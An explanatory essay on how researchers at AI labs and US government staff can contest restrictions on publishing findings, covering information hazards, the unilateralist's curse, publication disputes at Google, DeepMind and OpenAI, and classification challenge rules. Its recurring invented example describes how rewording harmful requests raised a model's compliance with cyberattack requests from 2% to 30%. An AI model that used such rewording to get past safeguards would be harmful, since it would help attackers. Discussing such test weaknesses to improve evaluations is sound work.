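# How staff at AI labs can contest restrictions on safety findings, and how they are protected

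## What it means to contest a restriction on findings

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ researchers who study whether those models are safe. The labs also decide which findings these researchers may publish or share with outsiders. Contesting such a decision means asking someone to reconsider it. US government agencies, and regulators of nuclear power and drugs, have run formal procedures for such disputes for years, but the question of how to handle them is newer at AI companies.

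Suppose that before each release, a lab gives its new model 500 requests for help with cyberattacks and counts how many it fulfils. The model fulfils 2%, and the lab publishes that figure and goes ahead with the release. A researcher at the lab then rewords the requests slightly, and the model fulfils 30%. She writes a paper arguing that the test is unreliable because the score depends so heavily on phrasing. Her managers forbid publication, saying that the reworded requests would show attackers how to get round the model's safeguards. They may well be right, but the paper would also embarrass the lab, which has just advertised the 2% figure.

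The managers have imposed a restriction, which is a decision by an employer or a government that staff may not publish or share a finding, or may do so only in part, late or with named people. The researcher can file a challenge, which is a formal request for a review of that decision. Only someone who already has access to the finding can file one, and it can ask for a looser or tighter restriction. A review panel decides the challenge. If the panel turns her down and she takes the matter to a different body, that second review is an appeal.

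She could propose to publish the two percentages and her method of analysis but leave out the reworded requests. Many disputes over findings probably have a middle option like this, which is one reason to have a panel that can look at the details.

### Challenges, whistleblowing and leaks

Challenging a restriction differs from whistleblowing, although the same person might do both. In *What Is Whistleblowing?*, its guidance for US intelligence staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines whistleblowing as the lawful disclosure, to someone authorized to receive it, of what a person reasonably believes is evidence of wrongdoing. Wrongdoing includes breaches of law or rules, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but not policy disputes or disagreements with management. In *Intelligence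 Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a report for the US Congress, DeVine (2022) adds that the protections exclude differences of opinion over analysis, unless the person has a reasonable concern that something is illegal or unconstitutional.

Those rules bind intelligence agencies, not AI labs, but they show a gap that the researcher falls into. Her dispute is largely about analysis. She thinks her managers have overrated one danger and underrated another, which may not break any law. To use a whistleblowing channel, she would have to present their decision as misconduct or argue that the faulty test is itself a serious public danger, whereas a challenge requires no accusation. Under the US rules on classified information, as the National Archives explains in *Classification Challenges*, a challenger need only question why information is or is not classified at a certain level. The Information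 Security Oversight Office, which oversees those rules, says staff who believe in good faith that a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it.

Leaking is the disclosure of a restricted finding to someone whom neither the employer nor the law authorizes to receive it. It differs from whistleblowing in its recipient and route, not its motive. An intelligence officer who sends classified evidence of a real crime to a newspaper has still made an unauthorized disclosure, and DeVine confirms that the whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to the media. In companies the distinction is less clear, and people lose jobs over it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, an account that all three dispute in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

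Employers also have a reason to want a route that works. DeVine argues that staff at intelligence agencies are more likely to use the official process if they trust it, and may otherwise keep quiet or take secrets elsewhere. This reasoning about incentives applies fairly well to AI labs, but DeVine offers no measurements to support it.

### Too much withheld, too much released

The researcher in the invented case wants a restriction loosened. Suppose instead that the managers had approved her paper with all 500 reworded requests, and a colleague on the security team saw it as a manual for attackers. The colleague would want a review just as much, and would want it before the paper was published.

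A mistake harms different people in these two disputes. If the lab wrongly withholds the finding, it harms the model's users, other labs that rely on the same test, and officials who took the 2% at face value. They are scattered and don't know there is anything to complain about, so the complaint has to come from inside the lab, most likely from the author. Authors also have a stake in publishing, because publications advance their careers. Bostrom (2011) remarks in *Information Hazards* that scholars are very likely to be biased in favor of their own field and that less prejudiced outsiders should join in such decisions. If the lab wrongly releases the finding, it harms whoever attackers choose to target. Those people will notice the attack but may not connect it to the paper. The likely objectors before release are security staff and governments.

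Both kinds of complaint arose in late 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London objected that the company was silencing them about AI. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the two companies were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods. The US National Security Agency had wanted more restraint and had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times story that AFP relayed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Two episodes prove little, but the complainants differed in influence. A government agency can telephone the head of a lab, while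 an employee who thinks the lab holds back too much has far less influence and so depends more on a formal procedure.

### Why a lab might be right to restrict a finding

The main worry is what is usually called an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from the spread of true information, either because the information does harm or because it enables someone to do harm. For example, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is dangerous because it is accurate. A sequence full of errors would be of little use to anyone trying to build the organism.

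Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can carry such a risk, and three apply to the researcher's paper. Her list of reworded requests is a data hazard, meaning specific material that an attacker could copy. The fact that rewording works is an idea hazard, because a capable attacker could work out the rest. There is also an attention hazard, because attackers who already roughly know the trick could learn from a leading lab's paper that this one, out of the hundreds they might try, is worth their time. Leaving out the list would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a similar remaining risk when they disclosed that the cryptographic weaknesses exist but withheld the methods. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret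 Thatcher tried to ban it.

A separate argument is about who should decide whether to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one member of a group can release something, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about releasing it. The larger the group, the more likely that person is to be mistaken.

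The arithmetic is short. Suppose that release would in fact do more harm than good, that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, and that they err independently of one another. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one releases the finding is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though nobody in the example is careless or selfish. Bostrom and colleagues derive *p*, each person's chance of error, from a model in which each person sees the true value of release plus a random error, and releases if the sum is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person errs about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance of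 a wrongful release is about one half.

The same formula also gives a reason against secrecy, though people tend to cite the curse in favor of it. Suppose that the finding is harmless and useful, that ten managers must all approve it, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A lab that requires separate approval from research, legal, security and communications staff has the same problem on a smaller scale.

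"The Unilateralist's Curse", by Bostrom and colleagues, discusses majority voting as one remedy. If ten voters each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that six or more err together is roughly one in 7,000. This understates the risk, because colleagues who share an employer and have read the same memo will tend to make the same mistakes. Giving the decision to one person also removes the curse. The paper uses the deliberately silly rule that the tallest member decides, which brings the error rate back to 10% but offers no protection against that person's biases. Much the same is true of a lab where one executive decides what is published.

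Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise an awkward historical objection to their rule of deferring to one's peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military situation in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so the rule would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear whether such a rule, had everyone followed it through history, would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, reads this concession more strongly, as an admission that the historical record does not support the rule. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, and that a vote could include people outside the circle of those with access. They also grant that where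 other pressures already hold people back, more deference would make matters worse. Employees who could lose their jobs for speaking are plainly under such pressure. Whether it outweighs the curse at a given lab depends on the facts there, and no formula can settle it.

### Why someone should be able to contest it

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants what is best for the world. The managers in the invented case may want that too, but they work for a company that gains from silence, and their honest estimate of the danger favors the company. Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes the embarrassment hazard, the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. Bostrom notes that such losses can cost firms billions of dollars, and also that a criminal faces an information hazard if the police might learn where the criminal is. A manager may therefore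 be right to call the paper an information hazard, but that doesn't settle whether to restrict it unless we also know who would bear the harm.

Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote on secrecy and national security, as saying that many insiders owe most of their power to their access to secrets. Even if the managers mean well, they have an interest in the case they are judging, and nobody checks their decision.

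Outsiders can't do the checking because they can't see what is missing. A reader of the lab's announcement sees the 2% figure and has no reason to suspect that a 30% figure exists. Critics can read and dispute a paper the lab should have held back, but they can't dispute a finding they never see, so the lab may never learn that it is too cautious. The 2% figure on its own is partial information. Bostrom points out that the danger sometimes lies in partial information, and that the best response may then be to release more.

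There is still a reason for caution, because the lab can lift a restriction later but cannot recall a published paper. This is a good reason to withhold a disputed finding while a panel considers it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it indefinitely without review, particularly when people are using the model in the meantime.

### The five working parts

Any procedure for challenges has to specify who may file, on what grounds, who decides, by when, and what protects the person who files. The US Central Intelligence Agency's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Challenges to Classification of Documents by Authorized Holders*, has separate sections on prerequisites, who hears a challenge, the initial decision, appeal, and a ban on adverse action.

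Outsiders cannot contest a restriction on a finding they have never seen, and showing them the finding would be the release in dispute. US classification rules therefore accept challenges only from people who already hold the information, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Using Classification Challenges to Curb Secrecy*. An AI lab would still have to decide whether contractors, former staff and external evaluators may file. External evaluators are outside organisations that the lab gives access to its models or records so that they can assess the models' safety.

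How much a researcher must show depends on her grounds for contesting the restriction. She might argue that the danger is smaller than her managers think, that others have already published the technique, or that the real motive is to avoid embarrassment. She can support the first two claims with evidence, but someone in her position could hardly prove the third. A procedure that required proof of bad motive would therefore exclude the cases that most need review.

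The managers who imposed a restriction are poor judges of it. If a panel from elsewhere decides instead, its members need access to the finding and enough expertise to assess it, and they may also need some privacy. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members seemed to voice less dissent once the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. A panel could publish its decisions and keep its discussions private.

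Deadlines can decide the outcome. The researcher's paper stays unpublished while the panel deliberates, so a panel that never answers has in effect refused her. The colleague who wants the paper stopped can also lose through delay, because the paper will be out before the panel meets unless the lab postpones publication during the review.

Protecting the filer means protecting them from retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, loss of access or other harm done to someone for filing a challenge or raising a concern. If only people with access may file, a researcher who loses access also loses the right to file another challenge. Yet loss of access looks milder than dismissal, and a manager can present it as routine security.

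## How AI labs decide which findings are released

AI labs usually impose restrictions when a researcher asks for permission to publish a draft, and sometimes earlier, when she proposes the project. Google's procedure is unusually well documented because Reuters obtained internal pages and correspondence about it. The Reuters report, published in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), describes two layers of review. The standard review checked papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, Google added a "sensitive topics" review, under which it asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects.

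The list of subjects included face analysis, bias in Google's own services, China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. According to one internal page, even harmless-looking projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". These categories explicitly include reputation but not misuse by attackers, unless "ethical" covers it.

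Reviewers could also intervene late. Shortly before publication of a study on recommendation systems, which choose what users of services like YouTube see next, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization in their draft, whereas in the published paper they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also removed every reference to Google products.

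Another of the papers, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its approval took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers. Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* describes an email that Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, later sent to hundreds of colleagues to complain about the edits. He said company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content.

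Some of this is ordinary legal caution, since few companies would want their own staff to write that a technology they sell may break privacy law. But replacing "dangers" with "risks" withholds no information from attackers, so safety can't explain that edit. Nobody outside Google can say how many papers went through similar edits. Reuters found three whose authors were asked not to cast Google's technology in a negative light, while Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said its researchers had more than 1,000 projects in the previous year, including over 200 papers on responsible AI.

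### Timnit Gebru's departure and the changes Google promised

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. She submitted it for internal review on October 7. Google approved it a day later, according to Vice, but managers later told her not to publish it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored too much relevant research, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported.

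Gebru had been given a scholarly reason, and she wanted to know who had given it. Data Center Dynamics reports that she asked for the names of everyone who had commented on the paper, and that Dean refused. By Dean's account, she said she would resign unless Google met several conditions, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. She had asked to discuss a leaving date after her vacation, and lost access to her work email before she returned. She had also sent colleagues an angry message, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

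Dean also said that Gebru had not allowed the required two weeks for review. Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff group, disputed in a letter that the rule worked this way in practice, citing data from internal reviews. If a company enforces a deadline only against papers it dislikes, the deadline is not the real reason it stops them. Although the dispute was widely reported, outsiders could not tell which procedure had stopped the paper. Reuters could not determine whether it had gone through the sensitive topics review.

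Google promised changes in February 2021. In a memo quoted in SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits after controversy*, Dean wrote that the company should have handled Gebru's exit with more sensitivity and would clarify how it reviews sensitive research. At a staff meeting, according to a recording Reuters heard, Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said that Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, would clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess projects' risks. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting.

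A questionnaire might have spared authors some late surprises, but the changes Silicon UK reported did not include a second review by different people or a right to know who the reviewers were, which Gebru had asked for. Google dismissed Mitchell at about the same time, saying she had moved files outside the company. She had reportedly been using automated scripts to search for examples of the company mistreating Gebru.

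### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind, its London-based lab. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the combined lab had made it harder to publish. The story drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Authors also often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, which raises the chance that a paper is wrongly blocked.

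The main reason here was competition, which DeepMind hardly hid. It acknowledged that its policy had changed and said it still shared a lot of research. A six-month delay to a paper on how to build a better model does little harm to public safety. Other reported restrictions are more worrying. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind blocked papers that compared its Gemini models unfavorably with competitors, and in some cases papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, so as not to appear hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* likewise reports that the lab held back work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

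These accounts come from anonymous staff quoted in one newspaper, but Carlini had made a similar complaint under his own name about four weeks earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he was leaving DeepMind because getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default and not hedged like a legal brief, and he said DeepMind's leadership did not share those beliefs. He gave no details of particular papers, but said he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". Some of a lab's papers may therefore exist only because an author was stubborn, which makes its list of publications a poor guide to how easily its staff can publish.

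Carlini moved to Anthropic, which he thought treated safety as something to publish rather than as a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances. His account is encouraging, but he was a sought-after recruit and formed this impression before he started work there.

### OpenAI and its economic research

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leadership on how ready the company and the world were for far more capable AI, left in October 2024, partly because of constraints on publishing. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's outputs, from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies,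 but for him the constraints had "become too much". His other reasons for leaving included a wish to be less biased. The post doesn't say who applied the policies or whether an author could ask for a second opinion.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarizes a report in WIRED, says he told colleagues in a farewell message that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had also left. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred favorable results, like a report that its AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

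Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that "we are not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and so must take responsibility for outcomes. This could mean that OpenAI should work on solutions as well as describe problems, which is reasonable. It could also mean that researchers should withhold a finding until the company has a solution, which could take years. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work.

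The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane became known for political damage control. An economist who appealed up the chain would soon reach an executive whose job was the company's public standing, though this proves nothing about any one paper. OpenAI's post *The “How” and “Why”* has since described how the team chooses its work. It lists layoffs among the team's subjects, so the topic is not off limits, but it does not explain who approves the results.

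### Reports by external evaluators

Labs also control what outsiders may publish about models they have tested. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with external evaluators. Evaluators may use their work in noncommercial research and publications only if they disclose no confidential information without permission and get OpenAI's written approval first. "Confidential information" includes unreleased models, their outputs and anything the evaluator creates by using them. A dangerous flaw that an evaluator finds in a model before its release is therefore OpenAI's confidential information under the contract.

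OpenAI says that it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. But the printed approval clause doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal, set a deadline for an answer or provide for an appeal. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, so the full contracts may contain more terms.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI ran experiments to see whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR had marked six of the 17 as urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those. The sixth was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities count as "High", the level at which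 OpenAI's safety framework treats them as seriously dangerous.

METR's discussion of that sixth recommendation originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. METR complied, and disclosed in a footnote that it had done so and that its conclusions had not changed. OpenAI's reason is plausible, since a company that expects outsiders to quote its drafts will probably stop sharing them. But the deleted reference concerned the only urgent point that remained unresolved. Readers can see METR's criticism that OpenAI had published no clear criteria, but they can't see how the text had changed.

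METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions in an online discussion: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that they changed neither the conclusions nor the tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post not meant as formal oversight. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's "comms and legal team" also had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its earlier post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice. METR doesn't accuse that team of softening anything. But if the purpose is to check facts about a model, communications staff are an odd choice, because OpenAI's researchers know the model far better.

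### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in internet cryptography are a much better case for secrecy. The US National Security Agency warned, in a statement quoted in WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, that attackers are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. The remedy is to switch to newer encryption standards, which takes time. American and British authorities had set a goal of early 2031. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. A paper that explained the attack now would reach attackers well before most defenders had switched.

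OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government first, and say they then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They made their joint statement three days after the agency's public warning on December 2. According to Khaleej Times, the companies appear to be continuing the research despite the agency's reported request to halt it.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic published both attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. It withheld the methods in December, when systems in use were at stake. This is what one would expect if safety were the real reason for withholding them. Both companies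 also had a selfish reason to publish, because a full account of the December attacks would have brought them a good deal of scientific credit.

The companies' decision to also withhold the exact dates of their discoveries fits less well. Dates might help an adversary estimate how quickly AI can find such flaws. They would also show how long each company waited before telling the government, while the joint statement says only that they did so "promptly". The statement doesn't explain why the companies withheld the dates, and either could be the reason.

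### What a member of staff who disagreed could have done

An Anthropic cryptographer might think the companies should at least name the affected algorithms, so that network administrators would know what to replace first. A colleague might think even the announcement was a mistake, because it tells rivals where to look. Both could argue with their managers. If that failed, the cryptographer could not go to a journalist without leaking, and the colleague would have had to act before the announcement. Government officials influenced what was released, but nothing in the joint statement indicates that staff who disagreed could do so too.

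The people in the earlier disputes mostly tried informal pressure. Gebru set conditions and lost her job. Carlini wrote to hundreds of colleagues, kept pushing papers through for four more years, and then left. Brundage and Cunningham also left. Resigning works best for people with other job offers, a privilege that Carlini acknowledges. An anonymous DeepMind researcher quoted by ITdaily called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and a junior scientist with few published papers has little to bargain with. Staff who take a dispute outside the company also risk dismissal, as OpenAI's disputed dismissals of October 2026 show. Staff can also use the labs' procedures for raising concerns, but these do not necessarily give anyone the right to have a restriction reviewed.

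None of the published accounts of these disputes describes a formal challenge decided by a separate panel. Such a route may have existed somewhere, and its successes could have gone unreported. But Gebru and Carlini were senior and well informed, and it seems unlikely that both would have turned to mass emails if a decent internal appeal had been available.

### One review for several purposes

At Google, a single review covered legal trouble, public relations and ethics. At OpenAI, a communications and legal team approved evaluators' reports, and the company said it was checking them for confidentiality and accuracy. A single approval is quicker than several, but an author whose work is refused then learns very little about why.

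A reviewer could block one of the DeepMind papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' models because attackers might use it before the other company has fixed the flaw. This is a good reason, and security researchers routinely delay publication for it. The reviewer could also block the paper to avoid a quarrel with a competitor, which the scientists reportedly said had happened. The author and everyone else get the same answer in both cases, so they can't tell from it why the paper was blocked, and even the reviewer may not be sure which reason mattered more.

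A written record of the lab's reasons, made when it imposes the restriction, would help to tell them apart. The record would name the people who decided, the passages they objected to, the harm they expected and the date or event that would end the restriction. If the lab's reason is an unfixed flaw, it should release the paper once the other company has fixed it. If the reason is dangerous details, the lab should accept a version without them, such as one that gives the two percentages in the invented case but leaves out the reworded requests. If the lab still refuses after its stated concern has been resolved, it has some other reason for the restriction.

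Reviewers can cite security when their real concern is embarrassment, even when they record their reasons. But the record commits them to a factual claim that someone else can check, provided that person has access to the finding and does not report to the people who restricted it.

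## Challenging a classification decision in the US government

Staff at US government agencies can formally challenge a decision to classify information. An official who classifies a document must mark it with a reason, and anyone with authorized access can ask the agency to review the decision, then appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. The main rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. Under the order, information is Confidential if its unauthorized release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

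### What a classifier must be able to justify

Only designated officials may classify new information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage its release could do, and must mark the document with their name or identifier, a concise reason, and a date or event that ends the classification. The date is normally no more than ten years away but can be up to 25. An official who has significant doubt about whether something needs classifying must leave it unclassified.

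Most classification is derivative, which means that someone applies an existing decision to a new document. An analyst who summarizes a Secret finding in a memo has to mark that part of the memo Secret, even if she disagrees. One mistaken decision can therefore spread to many later documents.

The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. These rules don't bind AI companies, where concerns about reputation and competition have both contributed to restrictions. A government official who knowingly classified a report for either reason could face penalties from a reprimand to dismissal, though the official could still claim the reason was national security.

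The reason marked on a classified document may explain little, because it need only cite a category, such as weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The implementing rules, published in *Subpart B—Classification* of the government's online regulations (eCFR), do not require the classifier to write down the expected damage when classifying the document. The classifier must be able to do so later if someone challenges the decision. A challenge may therefore be the first time anyone has to explain in writing what harm the release would do.

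### Who can file, and what they have to show

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Department works with a Secret report on a flaw in radio software. She notices that the manufacturer described the same flaw on its website a year ago, so she thinks the paragraph describing it should be unclassified.

Section 1.8 of the order covers her because she is an authorized holder, someone with cleared access to the information. It also covers contractors and staff of other agencies who have access. She must act in good faith and put her challenge in writing, but she can simply ask why a paragraph is classified Secret. She doesn't have to prove that the information is harmless or that anyone had a bad motive. This is sensible because the classifier is supposed to know what damage to expect from disclosure, and she may have no way to find out.

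The CIA asks for more. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover people outside the CIA who hold its information. Challengers must give their full name, agency and job title, explain why they think the classification is wrong, and file in their official capacity, not as private individuals. A nervous or uncertain employee could find that much harder than asking a question.

Under section 1.8, each agency must offer review by an impartial official or panel, but the order does not define "impartial". The analyst sends her challenge to an official with the power to classify that information, who may be the person who classified it. At the CIA, the head of its classification management group decides after consulting the originator, and a panel of the agency's own information officers hears any appeal. If the panel is divided, any member can refer the case to a manager, and a further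 disagreement can go to the CIA's associate deputy director. A challenger who loses there may appeal outside the agency, but must send the appeal through the group whose head first refused the challenge.

Agencies must also ensure that nobody suffers retribution for a challenge made in good faith. The CIA promises this in its letters to challengers. Under a Justice Department regulation that CustomsMobile (1997) reproduces, staff who think they have suffered retribution must report it to the inspector general or the Office of Professional Responsibility. A rule on FindLaw, for the office that negotiated Micronesia's political status, let challengers remain anonymous on request. Anonymity probably protects challengers better than a promise does, although colleagues in a small office could often guess who had made the challenge.

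She doesn't have to start with a formal challenge. The implementing rules encourage staff to raise doubts informally, partly to limit the number of formal cases. If the classifier hadn't seen the manufacturer's website, a phone call might be enough to resolve the matter.

### When information is too open

Section 1.8 also covers information that a holder thinks is wrongly unclassified or classified at too low a level. Under the CIA's rules, the challenger must mark the challenge and the related documents at the level they think is correct, and so has to treat the material as classified at that level before anyone has agreed that it should be.

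The general rules are less even-handed while a challenge is pending. Classified information stays classified until there is a final decision to release it, but eCFR's section on challenges has no matching rule to stop the release of unclassified information while someone disputes its status. Another part of the order partly fills this gap. Employees and contractors who lack the power to classify must protect anything they produce that they believe should be classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

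An objection raised after publication is much less likely to succeed. Once an agency has properly declassified and released information, it can reclassify it only if the agency head approves in writing, document by document, and if the agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing attention to it, which is hardly ever possible for anything that has been on the internet. The security colleague in the earlier example, who feared that a paper with 500 reworded requests would help attackers, would face the same difficulty, so a 30-day hold before publication would help him far more than a right to object afterwards.

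### One challenge from start to finish

If the Defense Department analyst files on March 1, her agency must answer her in writing within 60 days, by April 30. If it needs longer, it must acknowledge the challenge, give her a date for its answer, and tell her that she can take the challenge to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) if it hasn't answered within 120 days. The 120 days end on June 29, and she then has 60 days, until August 28, to file with the panel.

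If the agency instead turns her down on April 30, she has to appeal within the agency before she can go outside it. If she appeals that day and hears nothing for 90 days, she can file with ISCAP from July 29 through September 27. If the agency rejects her internal appeal sooner, she has 60 days from that decision to file. Her letter to the panel should contain no classified information, so she identifies the documents and the panel's staff obtain them from the agency.

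The CIA counts the first of these deadlines in business days, so its 120 days last about 24 weeks. A challenger who filed on March 1 and received no response would have to wait until mid-August.

*The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Bylaws, Rules, and Appeal Procedures* (2012), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), sets no deadline for the panel's decision. If the panel rules for the analyst, the head of her agency has 60 days to petition the President to overrule it. The President has no deadline either, and her paragraph stays Secret throughout.

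The early deadlines are still useful because they prevent an agency from blocking a challenge by ignoring it. OpenAI's published terms for external evaluators contain no such safeguard. Agencies must also handle staff challenges separately from public requests for documents. In fiscal year 2017, more than 20,000 public requests for declassification had been waiting for over a year, so a shared queue would have made the 60-day deadline meaningless.

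### What the procedure leaves out

According to the National Archives, ISCAP cannot review Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act protects them separately. Restricted Data covers such matters as the design of nuclear weapons. Formerly Restricted Data mostly concerns the weapons' military use and, despite its name, is still classified. If a document contains either kind of data alongside ordinary classified information, ISCAP can review only the ordinary classified information.

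An agency can also decline to process a challenge if the same information has been challenged in the past two years or is the subject of pending litigation. This prevents repeated filings, but it could also block a second person with a better argument. The analyst, for example, might have evidence from the manufacturer's website that an earlier challenger lacked.

ISCAP also has a two-year limit, but the official texts define it differently. Under the order, the panel will not take a case if it or a federal court has reviewed the information in the past two years. The 2012 bylaws refer instead to a review under the Freedom of Information Act or a mandatory declassification review, in which a member of the public asks an agency to declassify a particular document. Read literally, the bylaws would let an unrelated person's failed request block a staff member's appeal. The National Archives'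 instructions to challengers use the order's version, which makes more sense.

Finally, section 1.8 does not cover texts that staff must submit for approval before publication. The analyst can ask her agency to declassify the paragraph, but she cannot use section 1.8 to get her own article about it approved.

### How often staff use it

Agencies reported 721 formal challenges in fiscal year 2017, according to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*. They upheld the classification in 638 of these cases, overturned it at least in part in 58, and closed the other 25 for administrative reasons.

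In the same year agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions, and there was one challenge for every 81 of them. There was one challenge for every 69,000 derivative decisions, but this comparison is a little unfair because the total of about 49 million is an estimate that ISOO finds hard to verify, and many of those decisions repeated earlier ones. Neither ratio is exact, since staff can also challenge documents from earlier years.

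The distribution of challenges is more troubling. The Defense Department reported 677 of the 721, while six of the main intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), reported three in total. The Defense Department is enormous, but its size alone can hardly explain the gap, since the intelligence agencies handle secrets all day. Their staff may settle doubts informally, or the need for secrecy may be clearer in their work. They may also think that a challenge would hurt their careers. ISOO's figures don't show which of these explanations is correct.

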